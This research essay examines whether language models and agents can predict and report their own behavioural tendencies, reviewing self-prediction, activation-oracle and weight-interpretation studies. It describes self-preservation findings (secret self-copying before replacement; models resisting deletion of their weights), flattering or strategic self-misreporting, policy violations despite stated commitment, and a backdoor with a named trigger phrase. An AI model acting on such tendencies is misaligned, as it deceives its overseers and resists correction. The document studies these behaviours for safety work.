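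Descriptions can also add cues that the real situation lacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, imagine asking a model whether it would secretly copy itself before its developers replaced it. The question contains both the threat and the idea of self-copying. A working agent in that position might instead receive chat about lunch, a fire safety policy and an email that mentions an update in passing. It would have to notice the threat and think of copying itself on its own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also note that models often give different answers to differently worded descriptions of the same situation. At least one of those answers must be a false prediction.

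They give jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, as a particularly hard case. A model responds differently to a question about what it would do with a jailbreak than to the jailbreak itself. Self-simulation doesn't seem to solve this safely, because if the model imagined the jailbreak in enough detail to set off the same computation, the jailbreak might affect the model as it answered.

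Long interactions are also difficult to predict because an agent's first action changes what it sees next. To predict its second action, it has to imagine both its first action and how the environment responds. If it predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and errors are independent, it will predict a whole sequence of 20 steps correctly only about 36% of the time.

Agents also run inside a *scaffold*, software that gives a language model tools, memory and prompts to reason with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. If that model predicted its performance by imagining a quick answer, it would expect to fail at many puzzles it would solve after reasoning.

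Finally, nobody can fully describe a condition such as "any large order next year". The orders may come from suppliers that don't exist yet, through software that nobody has written. A model could imagine a sample of orders, but it would have to guess which ones were likely. If agent A imagined ten orders between £12,000 and £18,000, it would find that it asked about all of them and might report a rate of 100%. Its rate over orders spread evenly up to £50,000 is 25%. Blandfort and Pawar likewise distinguish predicting one's response to a single prompt from predicting how one behaves across contexts.

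### When the answer is a decision

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued that we usually answer questions about what we believe by thinking about the subject of the belief. In his example, someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, and you consider the state of the world rather than the state of your mind. Philosophers call this the *transparency* of self-knowledge. Richard Moran extended the idea to intentions. If a friend asks whether you will come to a party, you normally consider whether to go, and your answer expresses a decision.

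You could instead look at your record and say that you will probably cancel, as you usually do. Moran thinks that if you answer only in this way, you treat your own choice as something that happens to you. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler's history is good evidence that he will gamble again, but his resolution is a commitment he has to keep, not a prediction based on that history.

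A language model might answer questions about its behaviour in the transparent way. Suppose a language model answers questions on agent A's behalf while the four formulas still handle the orders. When asked about a £50,000 order, the language model reasons that the sum is large, a mistake would be costly and approval takes only a few minutes. It concludes, "Yes, I would ask." It has reasoned only about the order, not about *c*. The decision is sensible, but it doesn't affect the score, so A would still place the order without asking.

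An answer reached by deciding is a reliable prediction if the decision lasts and controls the later act. It is also reliable if the agent would reason the same way when the order came and then act on its conclusion. In that case, deciding is a kind of self-simulation, because the agent goes through its later reasoning in advance. But a bare language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so a decision made in one has no direct effect in another. And reasoning in advance gives the wrong answer if something other than reasoning drives the act, or if the situation adds pressures that the question left out.

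*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tests how well such commitments hold. The researchers asked agents how committed they were to complying with a policy, then pressured them to break it. A judge rated the agents' stated commitment at 4 or 5 out of 5 in every run, but the agents still broke the policy in 6.2% of runs with GLM, 5.5% with DeepSeek and 2.9% with Gemma.

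As predictions, these statements were right at least 93% of the time. But every agent expressed strong commitment, so an operator couldn't use the statements to tell which runs would end in a violation. The agents may have been as sincere as the gambler. An overseer would learn more from an agent that said both that it was committed to the policy and that it broke the policy in about one in twenty runs like this one.

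### Whether deciding rules out predicting

Some philosophers, including Levi (2007) in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argue that an agent deciding between options should not assign probabilities to which one it will choose.

Levi's argument uses a bet. Suppose an agent can still choose whether to ask for sign-off, and prefers to ask. Someone offers it a bet that pays £1 if it asks. Since the agent can take the bet and then ask, it should be willing to pay anything up to £1. If the price an agent will pay for a bet shows how probable it considers the outcome, this agent is certain that it will ask. But then it no longer regards not asking as a serious possibility, and it has nothing left to decide. Principles of rational choice would therefore never rule out an option that was still open.

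Levi accepts that an agent could have such probabilities without contradiction, but says they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz objects that to learn how likely an agent thinks an act is, one should ask what bet it would accept separately from the act, rather than what bet it would take together with the act. Levi replies that if the bet really is separate, the agent isn't choosing whether to perform the act, so it may predict as freely as anyone else.

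Hájek rejects the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). People who are deciding usually have evidence about what they will choose, including their past choices and perhaps a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. If you are weighing job offers from two universities and one raises its salary by $10,000, you would naturally think you have become more likely to accept that offer, even though you haven't finished deciding.

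Hájek also disputes several steps of Levi's argument. A rational agent needn't be certain that it will choose rationally. Even if it is certain, it may not yet have worked out which option is rational, which is why it is still deliberating. And an agent that is sure it won't do something may still be able to do it. Hájek adds that the ban on assigning probabilities to your own choices would extend to other events. For example, your wife might be sure to worry if and only if you go to Iraq, and then you couldn't assign a probability to her worrying while you decided where to go.

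Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of Levi's thesis based on transparency. They compare a deliberating agent to a satnav that is recalculating, which may still have the old route in memory but has no route to recommend for the moment. They think much of the dispute is about which states should be called probabilities, since an agent could keep its earlier estimate on record while it makes up its mind.

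Hájek's reply seems more convincing for agents that take time to think, as all real ones do. But an overseer doesn't need to settle the dispute, because Levi's thesis applies only to a choice the agent is now making. Under the thesis, an agent can still predict next month's choices, provided the question doesn't lead it to start making them today. Everyone else can also predict what the agent will do, including a separate reporter that has no decision to make.

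### Reports that change what they describe

A prediction can also fail because the agent or its overseers respond to it. Let *r* be the probability that an agent reports for some act, and let *f*(*r*) be the chance that it performs the act once it has made that report. The report is accurate only if

*f*(*r*) = *r*.

Suppose the act is placing a large order without sign-off. The company sends the agent more reminders when it reports a higher probability of doing this, and the reminders make it less likely to do so. If the agent's probability of skipping sign-off after reporting *r* is *f*(*r*) = 0.8 − 0.6*r*, an accurate report must satisfy 0.8 − 0.6*r* = *r*, so *r* = 0.5.

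No other report is accurate. If the agent reports 0.8, the company sends many reminders and the chance falls to 0.32. If it reports 0.32 instead, the chance rises to 0.608. In this example, an agent that kept correcting its report this way would approach 0.5.

An agent that always does the opposite of what it reports can't give an accurate report. If it says it will skip sign-off, it asks for it, and if it says it will ask, it skips. Letting it report a probability of skipping doesn't help if it skips whenever the report is below 0.5 and asks otherwise. This example depends on the sudden jump in behaviour at 0.5. If *f*(*r*), the probability that the agent skips after reporting *r*, is continuous, then *f*(*r*) = *r* for some *r* between 0 and 1, so at least one accurate report exists.

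An agent that always keeps its word has the opposite problem, because *f*(0) = 0 and *f*(1) = 1. "I will skip sign-off" and "I will ask" would both be accurate, and the agent decides what it will do by giving one of these answers. Training a reporter only for accuracy gives it no reason to choose one over the other, though the company would have a strong preference.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a more general claim, that full information about a free agent and its situation may not be enough to predict its choice, even if the agent's decision involves no chance. The agent that defies its reports doesn't by itself establish this, because an observer who knew how it worked could predict its choice by keeping the prediction secret from the agent.

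The problem disappears when the report cannot influence the act, because *f*(*r*) is then the same for every *r*. Agent A skips sign-off on a £50,000 order whatever it reported, so the only accurate report is 1. Binder's experiments met this condition because the model made its prediction in one conversation and gave its actual response in another. An overseer could meet it by questioning a copy of the agent and keeping the answer out of the agent's memory and later training.

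However, overseers usually want such a report so that they can act on it. They can still get an accurate one by asking what the agent would do if nobody acted on its answer. If A says it would place a £50,000 order without asking, the company may block every order above £20,000. A will then never place that order, but its report was still true because it described what A would do without the block.

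## How well language models know their own tendencies

With self-simulation, the agent can answer a question about only one order at a time. A company usually wants to know something broader, such as how often the agent skips sign-off and which kinds of order lead it to do so. The agent could answer immediately if it already had a summary of its own tendencies.

### Predicting rates across many conditions

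Blandfort and Pawar looked for such a summary in twelve models, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's booking policy. Six of the models were small or mid-sized. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation consists of many conditions, and the researchers measured a rate for each one. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject. After the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, a user insists that another option is right, and the rate is how often the model gives in. The researchers then asked the model to predict its rate for each subject, and scored its predictions by their correlation with the measured rates.

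This score shows whether a model can predict in which conditions it gives in more often, not whether it can predict its overall rate. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0, even if that rate is its true average. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject.

Even a perfect predictor would not score 1, because the measured rates come from small samples. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the best achievable score, or *noise ceiling*, by simulating pairs of repeat measurements and correlating them. The ceiling is the square root of that correlation, so a correlation of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 0.9. They dropped cases with a ceiling below about 0.71 and cases where the model behaved the same way in every condition.

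| Information given | Whose behaviour the question was about | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The same rates, given to Claude Sonnet 4 | The model under test | 0.28 |
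| The exact test items | The model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, given to the other models | Each of those models itself | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured rates | Nobody was asked | 0.53 |

Giving the model information helped. But even with the exact items, it did about as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about itself. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that the general question is better.

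The last row is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it may seem. Models often behave alike, so the other models' measured rates predict any one model's rate well. But measuring those rates requires running the other models in the same conditions, and an overseer who could do that could usually run the model in question too.

Models' answers about themselves fit other models' behaviour about as well as their own. When models had seen the exact items, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. In another test, six models read measured records of their own and one another's behaviour and predicted the remaining rates, scoring 0.24 with their own record and 0.25 with another model's.

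### How much there was to know

A model can't show self-knowledge on an evaluation where every model behaves the same way. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation was specific to each model:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. The share was about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because models tend to do poorly on the same subjects, and about 0.97 for the airline policy.

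The airline evaluation had only seven test conditions, and the models saw only the opening of each long conversation, so they also had to predict how the conversation would go. These limits make it a weaker test of self-knowledge than it might seem.

The demographic bias evaluation is a fairer test. Models made yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans and parole, and predicted how much an applicant's demographic group would change their answers. The evaluation had 33 test conditions, and the models could see everything that defined each one. About three quarters of the reliable variation was model-specific. Even so, the models' predictions scored 0.26 both when the question was about themselves and when it was about AI agents in general.

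On this evaluation, the models' self-predictions still correlated weakly with their own behaviour after Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the other models' behaviour (partial correlation 0.15). This could reflect self-knowledge, but it could also come from reading the test items carefully.

### A flattering bias

Asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, did change how high their estimates were. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it deserves a little less weight than their planned analyses.

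The more flattering answer was sometimes the more accurate one. One evaluation measured how often a model picks an exam answer it believes is wrong in order to score higher. From a description alone, models predicted a rate for themselves that was 2 points below their actual rate, and a rate for AI agents in general that was 31 points above it.

Models may give different estimates for themselves and for a typical assistant partly because they interpret the two questions differently. When asked "would you", a model often answered "I would not" and gave a rate of exactly 0, which is more like a resolution than a forecast, whereas the same model estimated a frequency when asked about a typical assistant.

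Larger models did not clearly do better than smaller ones. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a real improvement is still possible. On some of the other evaluations, several of the larger models never misbehaved, so there was no misbehavior to predict. The researchers queried the models between June and August 2026, so the result doesn't cover models released since.

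### Training a model on its own record

Models might only need training to know their own tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on their own measured rates of answering "yes" to various kinds of question, then tested them on held-out kinds. The models became good at predicting their rates, but the training also changed their behaviour. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions after training still partly described its old behaviour, correlating at 0.95 with that and at 0.85 with its new behaviour.

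One could measure the new behaviour and train again, but that might change the behaviour again. The process settles only if the changes shrink. Gemma's behaviour barely changed, and its predictions matched its old and new behaviour about equally well.

Teaching a model about itself can change its choices. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on statements about what they are, with no preferences, intentions or actions in the data. The models' choices then moved in the predicted direction in 72 of 75 comparisons. Models that had learned to identify with their weights, for instance, became 45 percentage points more likely to reject an operation that would end those weights.

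Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from "Looking Inward", which teaches a model to predict properties of its response to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its self-reports about rates hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed a similar pattern, so being able to predict a single response evidently doesn't give a model knowledge of its tendencies.

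### Why a rate might not be represented

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation. A model produces each token in a *forward pass*, a single run of its computation. The activations of the pass that produces an answer to one prompt already contain the property of that answer, so fine-tuning only has to connect that information to a report. But a rate across many situations exists in the weights only as the policy itself, and no single forward pass contains it, so fine-tuning can only teach the model to associate a kind of question with a number.

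The purchasing example makes this plausible. The rate is calculated over many orders, but Agent A needs only its policy's output for a single order to handle that order, so it never needs to work out that it asks about 25% of large orders.

But a model could still have stored the result, or learned it from a document such as a company manual. So the argument supports only the claim that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to work out its own rates, which is weaker than the claim Blandfort and Pawar make.

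The researchers' data fit this explanation but don't establish it. Training on rates mostly improved the kinds of prediction it had covered, as they would expect, but narrow training often has narrow effects whatever the model represents. Training on yes-or-no rates also improved self-reports on the unrelated bias evaluation in all four models, even after the researchers allowed for the models' behaviour having become more typical. The improvement was 0.29 in Gemma and smaller in the others.

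All of this evidence also comes from what the models said and did, and a model might represent a rate without being able to put it into words. Blandfort and Pawar, who call their account an interpretation, propose training a linear probe to predict a model's rates from its activations, but they did not run this test. Even if such a probe worked, researchers would need to check that it had not merely found a cause of the behaviour, as a probe that read *c* in agent A would.

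### Tendencies that fine-tuning put there

More encouragingly, *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that models called themselves risk-seeking after training only on examples of risky choices.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* repeats this in three settings. Some models learned to choose risky gambles, some to write insecure code, and others to play a game in which they had to get another player to say a secret word without saying it themselves. The researchers then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. The models' answers showed awareness of the behaviour 100% of the time for gambles, 85% for code, and 66% or 56% for the word game, depending on the word.

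These models were fine-tuned with a very small modification that could only shift one layer's output back or forth along a single direction. Adding one fixed vector to the model's activations on every prompt worked about as well as the fine-tuning, so in these cases most of the trained tendency amounted to a constant shift in the activations.

A constant push toward words and options related to risk could be a simple explanation for the self-descriptions. It would make the model choose the riskier gamble and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The description would be accurate because it has the same cause as the choice, and the model wouldn't need to observe its own choices.

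This removes much of the apparent conflict with "Strangers to Themselves". Betley's models had to report the direction of a single strong tendency, while Blandfort and Pawar's had to report how a tendency varied between conditions. A constant push toward one option gives no information about that variation, so a model that correctly reported taking the risky option 90% of the time in every condition would have scored 0 on Blandfort and Pawar's test.

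Models also make mistakes about which way they usually behave, so the kind of question can't explain everything. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about their typical behaviour, such as what they do when they can't meet all of a user's constraints. Their answers matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Some of that success could come from knowing what assistants usually do.

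### Separate directions for saying and doing

Ordinary models may lack the common cause that fine-tuning creates. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added various directions to the models' activations and measured how much risk the models took in a card game and a balloon-pumping game, and how they answered personality and risk questionnaires.

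Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but never clearly changed behaviour in the games. Directions built from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but only weakly affected the questionnaire answers. The two sets of directions were close to perpendicular. The researchers could make a model report more caution while it took more risk, or the reverse, by adding one direction from each set with opposite signs. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

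Instructions such as "take maximum risks" produced directions that seemed to affect both. But once the researchers removed simple cues from these directions, such as a preference for larger numbers, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

These models may not have had a general risk-taking tendency to report. A direction built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. The questionnaires cover risk in general, while the behaviour may depend on a separate habit for each game.

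Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning like Betley's can strengthen a link between self-description and behavior that is weak in the original model. This seems the best way to reconcile the two sets of results. Many risky examples shift the model in the same direction, and the shift is general enough to affect its self-description too. An ordinary tendency may instead come from many separate habits that share nothing a self-description could draw on.

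Agent A's disposition is even harder to report. It comes from the starting value of *c*, so training left no trace that the agent could describe.

### When a trained tendency becomes reportable

Models can't always report tendencies they learned through fine-tuning, either. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences about some kind of product. Gregor Samsa, for example, might give one weight to a washing machine's noise and another to its price. The weights were random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense. They trained it only on choices between two products, and in separate conversations asked it how heavily it weighted each attribute.

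The model learned to make choices that reflected the true weights long before it could accurately report the weights behind its choices, and it was never trained to report anything. At one point in training, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but its reported weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the implied ones. Later in the same run, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

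Removing the trained changes layer by layer suggested that the information about preferences sat five or six layers earlier in the later model. Atkinson and colleagues think this was early enough for the model's existing machinery for describing things to use it. They tested the idea on a 14-billion-parameter version that had never learned to report its preferences well. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate.

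They also estimated which trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two sets of weights were more alike in models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the others. We would expect this if accurate reports draw on the same stored information as the choices. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the measure can't yet be used to tell whether a particular model's report is trustworthy.

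These preferences belonged to characters, and a model might learn about Gregor Samsa without learning anything about itself. The delay also didn't appear in the Gemma models tested. Even so, the result shows that a strong trained tendency can govern a model's choices before the model can report it. Whether the model can report a tendency depends less on the tendency's strength than on whether the information is available to the process that produces the report.

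### Tendencies behind a hidden trigger

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model normally names the capital of Peru correctly even if the user suggests Quito. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts is unchanged at about 88%, so testers could find the phrase only by guessing it.

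A constant push can't produce behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, because the push would have to depend on the phrase. One would therefore expect models to be worse at describing such behaviour. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that the self-awareness produced by narrow fine-tuning does weaken when the behaviour depends on a trigger.

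It is also easier in principle for a model to recognise that it has a backdoor than to name the trigger. The training may slightly change the model's behaviour or activations even when the trigger phrase is absent, and the model could use that change to report that something is unusual. To name the phrase, the model would have to produce it, but the backdoor only requires the model to detect the phrase in its input.

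Self-simulation helps only if the imagined prompt contains the trigger phrase. The company could ask agent A about a £50,000 order because it knew that orders might be large, but an overseer looking for a backdoor doesn't know which condition to ask about.

### Stated preferences and later behaviour

A model's stated preferences can also reveal something about its future behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to compare 72 entities that a person might donate to. Each model ranked them consistently, with a correlation of 0.91 or more between the order from pairwise comparisons and the order it gave when ranking them all at once. The researchers then tested whether these preferences predicted the models' behaviour in separate conversations.

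| Behaviour | Relation to the model's stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing an imaginary $100,000 donation | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five models |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, the opposite in one, no clear relation in two |
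| Longer research and hacking tasks on an entity's behalf | No detectable relation |

Predictions were most accurate where the behaviour was nearly the same as the original question. Recommending a charity and saying which charity one prefers both involve comparing the charities. A model can do both in the transparent way Evans described, by thinking about the charities and not about itself. So the high correlations show that the model's judgments are stable, but not that it has a view about how it will behave.

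The effects on reading questions were tiny. In the model where preference and accuracy were most strongly related, accuracy was 88.9% for the least-preferred entities and 89.5% for the most-preferred. The longer tasks used only ten entities per model, and Slama and colleagues warn that these tests could have missed a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, found that how long models persisted in an agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation.

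A model's preferences can be consistent within one kind of question and still predict its choices poorly elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' choices between outcomes, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices of the same kind. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict their choices in the last round of several games, where they had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would take for themselves.

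### Ignorance and misreporting

A false self-report is a failure of elicitation in ARC's sense only if the model has latent knowledge of the right answer. Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways of making it easier for models to admit to harmful behaviour. In one, borrowed from survey research, the model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the harmful behaviour gives an estimate of its rate, although no single answer is an admission. These estimates did not correlate with the models' actual behaviour.

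Anonymity didn't help either. A casually worded prompt, with a reassurance that models misuse forbidden tools all the time, got informative answers about this behavior from Llama 4 Maverick, with a correlation of 0.47. The same prompt did not work on the other models. If the models had been hiding accurate self-knowledge, one might have expected at least one of these methods to bring it out in more of them.

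Yet the answers did depend on how bad the behaviour sounded. Given a loose description of the exam test, a Gemini model predicted on average that it would pick the high-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time. When the description made clear that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to 0%. The new wording added no information about the model's habits and the test had not changed, so at least one of those predictions was badly wrong.

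The models also gave varied and somewhat informative answers about AI agents in general while denying that they would misuse tools themselves. They evidently had relevant information that they did not apply to themselves. They may have been dishonest, or may have sincerely believed that they behave better than other models. Blandfort and Pawar accept that their methods can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

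The bias evaluation is more useful here because the models' answers did not shift in a flattering direction. Even so, the models predicted no better when the question was about themselves. This is easier to explain if they don't know their own tendencies than if they are hiding them.

Atkinson's half-trained model is the clearest case, since it had no evident reason to hide how much a fictional character cares about a washing machine's noise. The model's weights contained this information and its choices depended on it, but the model could not use it in its reports. On the loose reading of ARC's signs, the model already knew the preferences, because a feature that tracked them had lowered its loss. The stricter reading requires the feature to help with something besides the choices themselves. On that reading, the model knew the preferences only later in training, when it could use the same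 information to describe them.

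## What a trained reporter can say about an unrepresented disposition

Atkinson's half-trained model contained information about its preferences before it could report them, so a better reporter might have brought that information out. Agent A may contain nothing of the kind about large orders. Suppose the company stops asking the agents about themselves and trains a separate reporter, which receives an agent's activations as it handles orders and then answers questions about it. However the company trains this reporter, it will be wrong about either A or B if four things are true:

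1. The reporter's answer depends only on the question and the activations it receives.
2. Those activations all come from orders like the ones in training, so no order is above £10,000.
3. A and B have the same activations on those orders.
4. A would place a £50,000 order without asking for sign-off, and B would ask.

The reporter receives the same input for both agents, so it gives the same answer about both and is wrong about one of them. Answering at random doesn't raise its average accuracy. If the reporter outputs "it would ask" with probability *r*, it is right about B with probability *r* and about A with probability 1 − *r*, which averages 50% for any *r*.

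Even a perfect direct translator could give the company a wrong answer, because the two agents give it the same thing to translate. This differs from the SmartVault problem, where training might produce a human simulator instead of a direct translator.

Real agents would never match this closely. Two training runs with different random seeds produce different activations almost everywhere, so a reporter could usually tell the agents apart. But the argument doesn't need identical activations. It needs only that the activations carry no information about *c*, the weight that decides what the agent does with large orders. If each run draws the starting value of *c* independently of everything else, and training never changes it, then for any activations *h* from small orders

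P(*c* = 1 | *h*) = P(*c* = 1).

If 70% of runs start *c* at 0, as in B, the most accurate reporter answers "it would ask" for every agent and is right 70% of the time.

Tendencies that training put into a model, by contrast, often do show up in its activations on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original on ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. An AI investigator given this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

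These traces appear to come from what the fine-tuning examples had in common. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference from a model's activations, the model got worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. The traces also faded when they mixed unrelated text into that data, and ordinary chat training left few or none. So the assumption that activations carry no information is often false for behaviour that narrow training rewarded, but it remains plausible for *c*, which no training example affected.

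### Letting the reporter see a large order

The company could give each agent a fake £50,000 order and pass the resulting activations to the reporter. The product *c*·*q*, which was 0 for every small order, would now differ between the agents, so the reporter could easily distinguish them. But the company could also just watch whether each agent asks for sign-off. It would then need the reporter only for things that the agent's action doesn't reveal, such as whether the agent asked because it noticed that the order was fake.

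The agent might instead imagine the order, as in self-simulation, and the reporter could then read the answer from the agent's activations. But this would still require the agent to process the order.

*Activation oracles* have the same limitation. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, fine-tuned to take activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained several on about a million examples. The examples included questions about the hidden instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. To pass an activation to the oracle, the researchers scaled it and added it to the oracle's own activations at a placeholder in the question.

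The oracles could recover some information that was not in the text. In one test, other researchers had fine-tuned models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another test, the models had learned facts about fictional people, and the prompt contained only a person's name. The oracles got about 14% of the facts right for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

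A model that hints at "moon" has to use the word's meaning to choose its hints, so this is latent knowledge in ARC's sense. The facts about fictional people are a less clear case. The open models could state over 80% of them when asked directly, much more than the oracles recovered. This may be because a model reading "My name is Maria Silva" has little need to retrieve Maria's favourite food. An oracle can read only what the prompt has brought into the activations, and an order for £4,000 brings in nothing about what *c* does at £50,000.

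Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and were not trained to express uncertainty. Even when an oracle answers correctly, it may have reconstructed the surrounding text from the activation and answered from that text alone, much as a human simulator would, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles' answers about subjects that Chinese models censor came mostly from what the oracles had learned in their own pretraining. An oracle asked about agent A might likewise describe how it expects a purchasing agent to behave.

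### Letting the reporter see the weights

A reporter that could read *c* could answer correctly about both agents. The company would find it useful, but it would not be a direct translator, because nothing in A represents the fact that A would skip sign-off. The reporter would have to infer that fact, as a doctor might infer from an X-ray that a bone would break under a certain load.

The difference affects what a developer can rely on. ELK aims only to extract what the model has already worked out. Working out what follows from billions of weights could take far longer than running the model, and the model's competence doesn't assure that the result is right. If the reporter is wrong about *c*, it has done its analysis badly rather than withheld anything.

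Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, developed *diff interpretation tuning*, a method that seems to read weights. A "diff" is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The method uses a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to a model without altering its existing ones. The researchers fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to bring up a different topic, such as American basketball, whenever a prompt began with a particular code. They then trained one adapter that, when attached to any of these copies, made it answer the question "What topic were you trained on?".

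On 100 copies of one model that it had not trained with, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, although the question did not contain the code. Without the adapter, the copies' answers scored 1.21. The adapter did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

But Goel and colleagues then trained an adapter to report the three-digit code itself, and it got none of the 100 right in any of the five models they tried. They suspect this is because, as with other backdoors, a model can recognise a trigger without being able to name it. An adapter trained on topics was also nearly useless for models trained on news stories, and vice versa.

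Despite its name, the method doesn't give anyone a list of weights to examine. The adapter works inside the fine-tuned model while the model answers a question. If *x* is the input to a layer, *W* the layer's original weights, Δ the change from fine-tuning and *R* the adapter's contribution, the layer's output is

*Wx* + Δ*x* + *Rx*.

Fine-tuning therefore affects the report only through the changes Δ makes to the activations during that answer. Goel's group say it remains open whether their adapters mainly interpret weights or activations.

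The argument about A and B therefore extends to adapters. Suppose A and B are language models that differ only in a weight *c*, which multiplies the output of a unit *q*, and suppose *q* stays at 0 while they read and answer the question. Then *c*·*q* is 0 in both models, each token gets the same probability from A as from B, and the adapter produces the same report from each. The reports can differ only if the mention of £50,000 activates *q*, or if the adapter activates it by changing the activations that feed into it. In either case, part of the model would be responding as if a large order had arrived. An adapter could in principle learn to activate *q*, but it would then be making the model simulate the situation.

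An activation oracle can only use activations from prompts that someone has already run. An adapter can influence the computation it reports on, so it could in principle reveal more. But this influence also makes its report harder to interpret, because the adapter may change what it is meant to describe.

### Learning from many other models

The company could also accept some errors and try to be right as often as possible. Suppose it has built 1,000 purchasing agents and tested them all on large orders. A reporter trained on the results might learn that 70% of agents ask, or that agents from one supplier nearly always do. When asked about a new agent, the reporter would give the answer that is usually right for agents of that type.

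This is a forecast, and it can be useful. Blandfort and Pawar found that other models' measured rates predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. But the forecast is based only on the agent's group, so if A and B come from the same supplier and the same training data, the reporter gives the same forecast for both.

A forecaster that bases its answers on what AI assistants usually do is the counterpart of the human simulator. It is right whenever the model is typical, just as the human simulator is right whenever the video shows what really happened. If the company trains its reporter only on typical agents, a forecaster gets the same loss as a reporter that bases its answers on the particular agent it is asked about.

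The company has one advantage over the vault's owners, who can't label the cases that would expose a human simulator because those cases fool people. The company can give an unusual agent a large order, see what it does, and include the result in the training data. A forecaster will get such agents wrong, so training will favour a reporter that correctly reads an agent's disposition, if the agent represents it.

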